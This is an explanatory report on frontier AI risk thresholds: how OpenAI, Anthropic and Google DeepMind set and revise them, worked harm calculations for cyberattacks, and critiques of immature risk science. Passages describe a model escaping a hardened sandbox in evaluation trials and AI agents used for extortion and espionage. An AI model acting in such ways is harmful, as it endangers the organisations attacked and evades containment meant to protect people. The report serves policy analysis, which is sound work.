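# Are frontier AI risk thresholds arbitrary? The positions, the tests and the evidence so far

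## What a threshold is and what it would mean for one to be arbitrary

In AI governance, a threshold is a point set in advance at which a developer or regulator must do something more about a model, such as guarding it more closely or holding back its release. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, list their thresholds in published policies, usually called safety frameworks, along with the safeguards each threshold requires. Researchers, companies and critics disagree about whether the science of AI risk is mature enough to set thresholds before results are known. One recurring charge is that the thresholds are arbitrary, a word that covers several different complaints.

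Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at all levels of severity, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI pledged to halt further development of any model at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The level below, High, requires only safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development.

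On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led trials in which the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in which it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of a hardened operating system. Two days after that finding, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra with added monitoring and limits on access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. Reaching the threshold therefore led to weeks of delay and tighter controls, and OpenAI itself judged when those controls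 were enough.

Most thresholds still rest on this kind of self-imposed duty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar ones. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies can also loosen their own commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI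 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains the Critical line.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act among the rules that now require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Such a requirement can still leave developers to choose their own thresholds. EU legislators did set one threshold themselves in the AI Act, measured in units of computation.

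### Capability, risk and compute

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help towards making known biological or chemical threats, compared with what the tools of 2021 offered them. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means they have.

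A risk threshold combines a probability with a size of harm. For example, US aviation regulators hold that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on their providers.

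Quantities that are easier to measure tend to be less closely related to harm. A developer can forecast the computation for a training run before starting it, but computation is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Capabilities take more work to test but are more closely related to harm. Risk is what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes capability thresholds as the compromise most companies have settled on.

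InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits based on another easily measured quantity, perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories could hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

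Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company decides how much risk to accept, models the steps from a capability to harm, and then finds the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In an invented example, a regulator accepts at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from one kind of attack, 20 groups attempt it each year, and a success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the deaths per success, so a model may raise the chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (20 × 1,000), or one in 2,000. The capability threshold is the level at which a model would help attackers that much. If 200 groups are trying, the permitted rise is only one in 20,000, and the threshold has to be lower. The method gives a reason for where the threshold is set, but that reason depends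 on a guess about how many groups are trying.

### Placement and classification

Using a threshold involves two judgements. Placement is the choice of where to draw the line, and classification is the judgement of whether a particular model has crossed it. In Astra's case the placement did not change, because OpenAI applied the same two conditions in September 2026 that it had published in April 2025. Its classification changed in 25 days, from "cannot rule out" to a definite crossing. The August decision was a precautionary trigger, in which a developer adopts safeguards because it cannot rule out a crossing, without finding that one has happened.

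Anthropic found it harder than it had expected to classify its models. They had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company remained unsure whether they had passed them. In biology, the models pass most of the tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that it is high.

A company can also move a threshold after judging a model against it. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold, which Williams and Freund give as full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, with the far higher one of compressing two years of AI progress into one year. Whether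 or not that was the aim, the company no longer had to make the awkward classification.

Vague wording makes the two judgements hard to tell apart. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level in biology could mean help that enables 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two evaluators who read it differently would be applying different thresholds, but might think they disagreed about the model.

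### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a threshold arbitrary are usually objecting to where it is set. Some mean that nobody gave a reason for it. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that the specific quantitative thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's policy lack rigorous justification. This kind of complaint can be tested by checking whether the developer published a reason, though a published reason can justify less than it seems to. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic loss runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and explains that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. That explains why the bar is high, but not why it is at thousands of people rather than hundreds.

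Others accept that the developer had reasons for its threshold but object that equally competent people would draw the line elsewhere. Testing this requires several judges to answer the same question independently, because a company's own documents record only where its staff drew the line. Similarities between company frameworks are weak evidence of independent agreement, since many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. At a 2025 meeting of experts described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned of groupthink. They also pointed out that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, so two experts could agree on every fact and still choose different thresholds.

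A more serious complaint is that models beyond the threshold are no more dangerous than models short of it. Compute thresholds are the most open to this complaint, since better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less computation, and some very large models are harmless. Capability thresholds can have the same problem. Koessler and colleagues note that danger also depends on how many malicious people want to use a model and how well society has prepared. They add that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Answering this complaint requires evidence about harm or something close to it, such as an experiment that measures uplift, and not just expert opinion.

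In the mildest sense, a threshold is arbitrary if it is a convention that could as well have been set a little higher or lower. The OECD compares thresholds to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. A sensitivity check tests how much the exact placement matters by moving the line slightly and seeing which models change sides and how much the expected harm changes. Large moves plainly matter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares compute thresholds a factor of ten apart. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations, then below the frontier, would be the most cautious and might burden developers needlessly. At 10²⁵, the models it caught might already be dangerous, and at 10²⁶, regulators would be dealing with new capabilities that are hard to predict.

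A threshold can be conventional in this sense and still be worth having. People's judgement doesn't suddenly change when they turn 18, but a fixed voting age is still better than deciding case by case. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about companies, which have strong incentives to argue after the fact that a risk was acceptable. Setting a threshold in advance makes that harder, though it also gives companies a motive to bias the estimates they compare with it.

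These complaints are independent. A company might publish careful reasons for a threshold that turns out to have nothing to do with harm, and a threshold set on a hunch might track harm fairly well.

### Reliability and validity

Kasirzadeh assesses Anthropic's safety levels using two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different evaluator makes it. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

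The Astra evaluation shows how a score could be repeatable without measuring only what it is meant to measure. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it might well score 100% again if someone reran the test. But OpenAI worried about contamination. If the model had seen the material in training, the score would partly measure memory. So the company built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

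Human judges can share an error in the same way. If they have read the same papers, assume the same kind of attacker and look at the same test results, they may agree closely and all be wrong. Even if ten evaluators all reported that a model passes Anthropic's quick biology tests, that would not settle whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

If two judges classify the same model differently against the same clearly worded threshold, at least one of them is mistaken. But if they disagree about where to set the threshold, perhaps neither is mistaken, because they may weigh a model's benefits against its dangers differently.

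### Three tests

An agreement test puts the same question to independent judges and measures inter-rater agreement, which is how far their answers match beyond chance. The question can be where a line should lie or which models have crossed it. The test directly checks whether competent people would draw the line elsewhere. Because it measures only reliability, high agreement does not answer the complaint about harm.

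In a forecasting test, people estimate how likely models are to cross a threshold by some date, and their estimates are later compared with what happened. Accurate forecasts would be a sign that the threshold marks a definite event and that forecasters understand what brings models towards it. They would also help address the complaint that thresholds are set by convention, by showing how much the choice of line matters. If forecasters expect models to pass a slightly higher line only a few weeks after the lower one, choosing between them changes the time available for preparation by only a few weeks. Forecasts are evidence about harm only when people forecast harm or uplift, since someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and know nothing about the danger.

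Testing the complaint that a threshold does not track harm means looking back at past decisions to trigger safeguards, or not to, and asking whether they look right now that more is known. If a company tightened its controls and no attack followed, the controls may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. If it did not tighten them, the record is easier to interpret, but severe attacks are rare enough that a few months without one is weak evidence. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, got ambiguous results, and observed that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

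None of these tests can settle the complaint that a threshold was set without a stated reason. The evidence on that complaint is whatever the developer or legislator published when it set the threshold.

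## The case that thresholds can be fixed now

People who favour fixing thresholds now argue that the end of training is a bad time for a company to decide how much danger is too much, because by then it has spent heavily on the model and wants to release it. Koessler and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk fixed in advance so that the company can't quietly adjust what it will tolerate once it has seen a risk estimate.

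Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, regard thresholds as one of the few things that might make a company refuse a release. They cite Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, from March 2025. Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, set below the threshold itself, and that revisions in the next few months might reach the threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Google could not have judged how close the model was without a threshold fixed beforehand. Newman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, so a developer that is unsure where danger begins would set its threshold lower instead of waiting to find out.

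Competition is another reason to fix thresholds now. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. One company can adopt a weaker trigger while claiming to meet the same commitments as its rivals, who then face pressure to follow. They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, and any company could set stricter rules for itself.

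A fixed limit shifts some of the pressure onto the risk estimate. To counter that, Koessler and colleagues would bring in outside assessors and ask different people to estimate different steps of an attack. A company can also rewrite the limit, as Anthropic did when it replaced its AI research threshold two weeks after struggling to rule out that it had been crossed. The argument for committing to thresholds in advance is therefore strongest for thresholds that outsiders help to set and can check. Newman and colleagues ask for this, and point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety.

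### What waiting costs

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its model's help. A company that postpones setting a threshold still makes this kind of choice, but the choice is hidden. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much risk to tolerate is very hard, and see this as a reason to start debating it early.

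The threat can also change faster than the science. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

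Anterola and colleagues describe what happened when Anthropic put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy listed them as a possible serious risk but left the threshold open because the right level was not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten at first, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the test but crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy that would have required precautions, though Anthropic may still have taken some.

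### Starting from a stated harm

Koessler and colleagues think a company can give reasons for its capability thresholds even when its risk estimates are poor. The company uses those estimates when it derives the capability thresholds from a risk threshold. When it later makes a decision, it relies mainly on capability tests, whose results are much less uncertain.

They want risk thresholds to inform the choice without determining it. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, so risk estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and how. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. That flexibility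 makes the scheme workable, but it also restores some of the discretion that precommitment was meant to remove.

Stating the harm also lets a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, if it measures both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Otherwise it may tolerate far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing.

Someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and other industries don't agree on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators evidently manage to use limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. But the range also shows that a threshold can be derived carefully from a starting number that another regulator would have set very differently.

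### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues carry the method through for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they work out the expected harm with and without AI, from the yearly attempts (N), the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h), and add up the differences:

Added harm = sum over all routes of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They then multiply by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. It is 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. It is less than 1 for more restricted access.

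The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors divide this among ten routes. They assign ordinary phishing, for example, 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion in total. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. That is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion of added harm.

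The estimate for ransomware against large companies starts from 50,000 attempts, half of them successful, with each success costing $4 million. The model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000. The estimate assumes that 60% of these succeed, which is the share of simulated network attacks that Mythos Preview completed in the later evaluation. The added cost is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten routes is $67.9 billion a year.

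The paper's point of comparison is $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's SB 53. Staying below it would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The comparison is rough because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is mostly the sum of many small crimes in a year.

The added harm in billions of dollars a year depends on the form of release and on the starting estimate of cybercrime:

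| Form of release | If cybercrime costs $100bn | If it costs $500bn | If it costs $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Trusted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

### Changing the inputs

The estimate for public access stays far above $1 billion throughout the table. The calculation assumes that AI does nothing for defenders, but even if better defences cancelled all the added low-skill crime, such as phishing and simple malware, about $18 billion would remain.

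The figure for trusted users is more fragile because the authors assume, without measurements, that vetting keeps out all but a tiny share of the misuse that public access would allow. If a little over three times as much got through, the total would pass $1 billion even with the central estimate of cybercrime. A regulator deciding whether trusted access is safe enough would therefore need to audit the vetting.

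The success rate for skilled intrusions has relatively little effect on the estimated total harm, because almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime. At GPT-5.5's level, two completions in ten, the total falls to $55.9 billion, and for a model that never completes the simulated attack it is still $49.9 billion. The authors also estimate the ransomware success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. This gives 8.4% instead of 60%, and they don't resolve the conflict. Using 8.4% would cut the contribution of skilled intrusions from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total would still be above $52 billion.

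The most important inputs may be the percentage increases in attacks, which the paper never varies. They are 20% for phishing and between 2% and 15% for the other routes. To bring public access under $1 billion, every increase would have to be about 68 times smaller, so that phishing rose by 0.3% instead of 20%. That seems unlikely for a model that writes convincing messages cheaply, but the paper doesn't measure it. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that existing attackers do no better with AI than before. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, that route would add $32 billion, not $12 billion.

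The authors describe all these parameters as illustrative priors that they calibrated themselves, and warn against using them for release decisions. They also chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill crime is a modelling choice. Later data may not correct it quickly, because an extra $50 billion a year would be hard to detect when estimates of the total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

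A line derived this way is still less arbitrary than saying that help must be "meaningful", because a critic can replace any input they reject and see whether the conclusion changes. Here the exercise gives a fairly strong reason not to offer such a model to the public without effective safeguards, but only a weak reason to trust any particular access scheme. It does not locate a capability threshold, because the estimated harm is about fifty times the benchmark even for a model that fails the network test every time.

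### The thresholds the paper proposes

Anterola and colleagues accept that their cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the lowest level if it completes any run through the simulated network attack within 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. No model had done this before 2026, and the authors think a change from no complete runs to some is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. They fix the token limit because models get further when they can process more text.

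The rule is less simple than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. To guard against a lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval it uses, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has about an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The paper says that the number of attempts must be set in advance, but not what it should be.

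They also published this threshold in July 2026, three months after the first two models crossed it. The threshold may be sensible, but they set it knowing the results, so it is a poor example of the precommitment they and others want.

The paper gives no number for biology. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, prepare it and release it, and the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If the laboratory stages keep the overall chance at one in a million, a model that doubles the chance of planning well raises it to two in a million. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how many would die, and there are too few attacks on record to estimate either. The paper sketches a threshold that would reflect a model's help with obtaining, preparing and releasing an agent, but it needs expert estimates for each stage that nobody has yet produced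 in a usable form. The method therefore fails on the risk for which several companies wrote their most detailed thresholds, though it identifies what to measure next.

The threshold for AI research is based on the pace of progress because there is no record of harm from automated research. A company crosses it when a model causes its AI systems to improve at least five times faster than their past trend for at least three months. This comes from the companies' own definitions, which require the same amount of extra progress if "several months" in OpenAI's framework means three. Doubling the pace for a year adds an extra year of progress, and so does a fivefold pace for three months, because each month adds four extra months of progress. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold would require twice as much extra progress.

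They tested Mythos Preview against it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later. That is a pace of about 44 points a year, 2.66 times the past trend of about 16. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to reach five times the past trend.

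Outsiders can check this threshold more easily than most, but it detects a speed-up only after it has happened. A company progressing at exactly five times the trend would make 15 months' worth of progress in the three months before it crossed the threshold. The index also can't show whether AI caused the speed-up or the company bought more computing power. The authors reply that faster progress may call for more safety work whatever its cause.

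### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues object that companies treat a model as dangerous on one side of a cut-off and safe on the other, and that words such as "significant" have no fixed meaning. They would replace the cut-off with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each state a variable can take. In their example of AI-assisted phishing, the variables include how believable the messages are, who the attackers are and how many messages the defences catch. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates those that depend on it. The last variable might be the level of risk, with states from "low" to "intolerable".

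Expert judgement fills gaps in the data, but counts for less as data arrive. Suppose experts think 10% of AI-written phishing messages get past filters, and the network counts their estimate as 50 observed messages. If 30 of the next 150 real messages get through, the estimate becomes 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. Anterola and colleagues' calculation cannot yet be updated in this way, and it uses single values where a network would use a range.

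Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill a complicated network, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. The final probability can't be checked against records of intolerable AI harm, because there are none. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted incidents such as the 2025 espionage campaign, which a developer could do now.

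Jackson and colleagues set out a method but do not propose a single definitive threshold. A network might put the chance of intolerable phishing risk at 5%, but someone would still have to define "intolerable" and decide whether 5% was too much. They think society should settle the definition, but worry that it will do so late, because the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little control over the companies and governments that decide.

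## The case that the science is too immature to fix them

Deriving a threshold requires at least a rough measurement of how much danger a model adds. Critics of early thresholds think nobody can measure this yet. They argue that a company that sets a threshold now is guessing, and that careful wording only makes the guess look like a research finding.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Kasirzadeh made an early version of this case in September 2024, about the first version of Anthropic's policy. She treats the policy as a measurement model, a social science term for a method of inferring something unobservable from observable evidence, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend from criminal history and drug use. In Anthropic's case, the unobservable thing was the risk of a catastrophe, and the evidence was a model's capabilities, its scores on dangerous tasks, where people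 would use it and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The company used this evidence to assign an AI Safety Level (ASL), a rank on a short scale. The ranks show that ASL-3 is worse than ASL-2, but they don't show how much worse and can't be compared with a limit on expected deaths.

Several of Kasirzadeh's objections concern what the scale leaves out. The policy counted only devastation that one model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. But attackers could combine several models that each stay below the threshold, and a model could contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of other causes. Developers can also improve a model after release by connecting it to tools or giving it more computing time per answer. She adds that red-teaming has built-in limits, and that the policy needed a way to hold the company accountable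 if it wrongly assigned a dangerous model to a low level.

Her objection to the numbers comes closest to the charge of arbitrariness. She argues that without a rigorous justification for specific figures, nobody can reliably define or measure a catastrophic event. Anthropic's first version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Anterola and colleagues summarise the bar in SB 53 as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the bar in the British government's register of national risks as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. A company that derived its capability thresholds from SB 53's figures would set them much lower than one that started from Anthropic's. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the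 figures and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning.

Anthropic conceded part of the point two weeks after Kasirzadeh's essay appeared. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer to leave room for models to grow between one round of testing and a threshold. Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the figure. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

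The same revision demoted the threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Under the first policy, such a model would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3 safeguards. One of the best-known thresholds in the field had therefore been a placeholder for thirteen months, and Anthropic later judged it too low.

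Defenders of early thresholds can accept all of this. A company can publicly correct a published threshold that turns out to be wrong, and one that is too low creates some unnecessary work, which is better than missing a danger. Some of Kasirzadeh's objections also have little to do with scientific maturity. For example, holding a company to account for a wrong classification takes an outside body with the power to do so, and better testing won't create one. She wants to keep companies' frameworks, but revise them with wider expertise, supplement them with other kinds of risk management and build them into regulation.

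### Capabilities standing in for risk

A second line of criticism compares AI with industries that have set limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines where AI practice departs from established risk management at each stage. Safety-critical industries set risk thresholds for particular uses. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the usual rule is that operators must keep reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable.

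AI companies mostly use capability thresholds in place of such limits. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show that a harm is possible but tend to leave out other things that determine the risk, such as who the attackers are. This makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be. An engineer can test a valve against a maximum failure rate, but a company that knows only that its model gives novices "meaningful" help can't work out whether a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests is enough or whether it needs to stop 99.9%. Companies also often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing, though the EU's code of practice calls for one.

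Choosing a baseline is a further problem for the many developers that judge marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that baseline. The baseline may be a world without AI, the company's last model or a rival's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can conceal a steady rise in risk. If each of five successive releases adds 10% to the previous one's risk, which every company might call a small addition, the total rises by 61%. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that a company holding to a fixed standard may be handicapped if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

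This industry body largely agrees with the critics about the state of the evidence. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on past component failure rates, but frontier AI estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers developers do give often come from expert judgment. This is a serious obstacle to setting the kind of limits that aviation and nuclear regulators use.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think that putting numbers on the chance that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity makes speculation seem more authoritative than it is. They grant that it may be too late to act by the time concrete evidence arrives, but reply that governments have to prioritize, and don't spend much effort on other speculative risks such as alien invasion.

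Their argument is about extinction, and most company thresholds concern smaller disasters, but the same problem affects risk thresholds for any rare event. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. Telling that apart from a 0.1% increase by counting cases would mean distinguishing one extra event in 10,000 opportunities from one in 1,000, and there are nowhere near enough recorded cases to do that. The estimate has to come from a model of how attacks work or from expert opinion, and the dispute is over how far to trust those.

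However, unreliable estimates don't favour inaction. If nobody can say whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million, the company releasing the model can't say that the probability is acceptably low.

The review by Ziosi and colleagues also complicates the idea that the obstacle is immature science. It lists eight open problems in setting criteria, estimating the level of risk and deciding whether to accept it. Ziosi and colleagues attribute only one of these, making risk models complete enough with so little historical data, to a lack of consensus among experts. They attribute two to poor implementation of things experts already agree on, and five to a bad fit between frontier AI and established risk management. One of the implementation problems is applying thresholds consistently across companies, which companies can start on without new research.

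### Three companies and cyberattacks

If the science fixed where danger begins, one would expect companies working from similar evidence to draw similar lines. Anterola and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds of three leading developers, which look quite different:

| Company and policy | Cyber threshold | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Deferred, because the right level and safeguards were unclear | Not settled | Not settled |
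| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Capability | Not stated |
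| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack, without human help | Capability | Not stated |

The same model can meet one company's threshold and not another's. Suppose a model automates intrusions into company networks, but few criminals have a use for it. It would meet OpenAI's High level on its abilities alone. Google DeepMind's threshold would require someone to estimate the extra harm, and the estimate might be too low to meet it.

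A model can also be harmful without being skilled. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, a model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add about $50 billion of harm a year, mainly through phishing and other low-skill crime. The wording of Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify whether millions of small frauds count as a high-impact attack, so it is unclear whether such a model would cross it.

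Differences like these may reflect different concerns rather than guesswork. A company worried about the total damage from crime has reason to define its threshold by harm, while one worried about what a capable attacker could do next month has reason to define it by ability, which it can test before release. Anterola and colleagues think that Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets, and that a common minimum is feasible there. They don't think one is feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at the other two companies.

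Anthropic's missing cyber threshold is harder to explain by the immaturity of the science. Anthropic made that argument when it deferred the threshold in version 2.2 of its policy. But OpenAI had published two cyber thresholds a month earlier, with much the same research available, and later classified GPT-5.5 and Astra against them. So the state of the science did not prevent a company from writing a usable threshold, though it may have prevented a well-justified one. The three policy updates that Anthropic logged between April and May 2026 don't mention restoring a cyber category.

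### Grading the frameworks

Comparing the wording of thresholds shows that they differ, but not how well companies justify them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to grade this by scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

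The part most relevant to thresholds is risk tolerance, the graders' term for a company's own risk threshold. In the ideal framework, the company first states this tolerance. It then chooses measurable signs of danger and sets, for each, the level of protection required once a test result passes a certain point. It models the risk to show that these pairings keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, and it adds a safety margin. If it can't reach the required protection, it pauses.

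Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

To find out how much of this was avoidable, Stelling and colleagues scored an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. It scores 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes tolerances and thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that people are still developing. The low overall score is some of the better evidence for the immaturity case, because even the best parts of existing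 frameworks combined fall well short of the standard.

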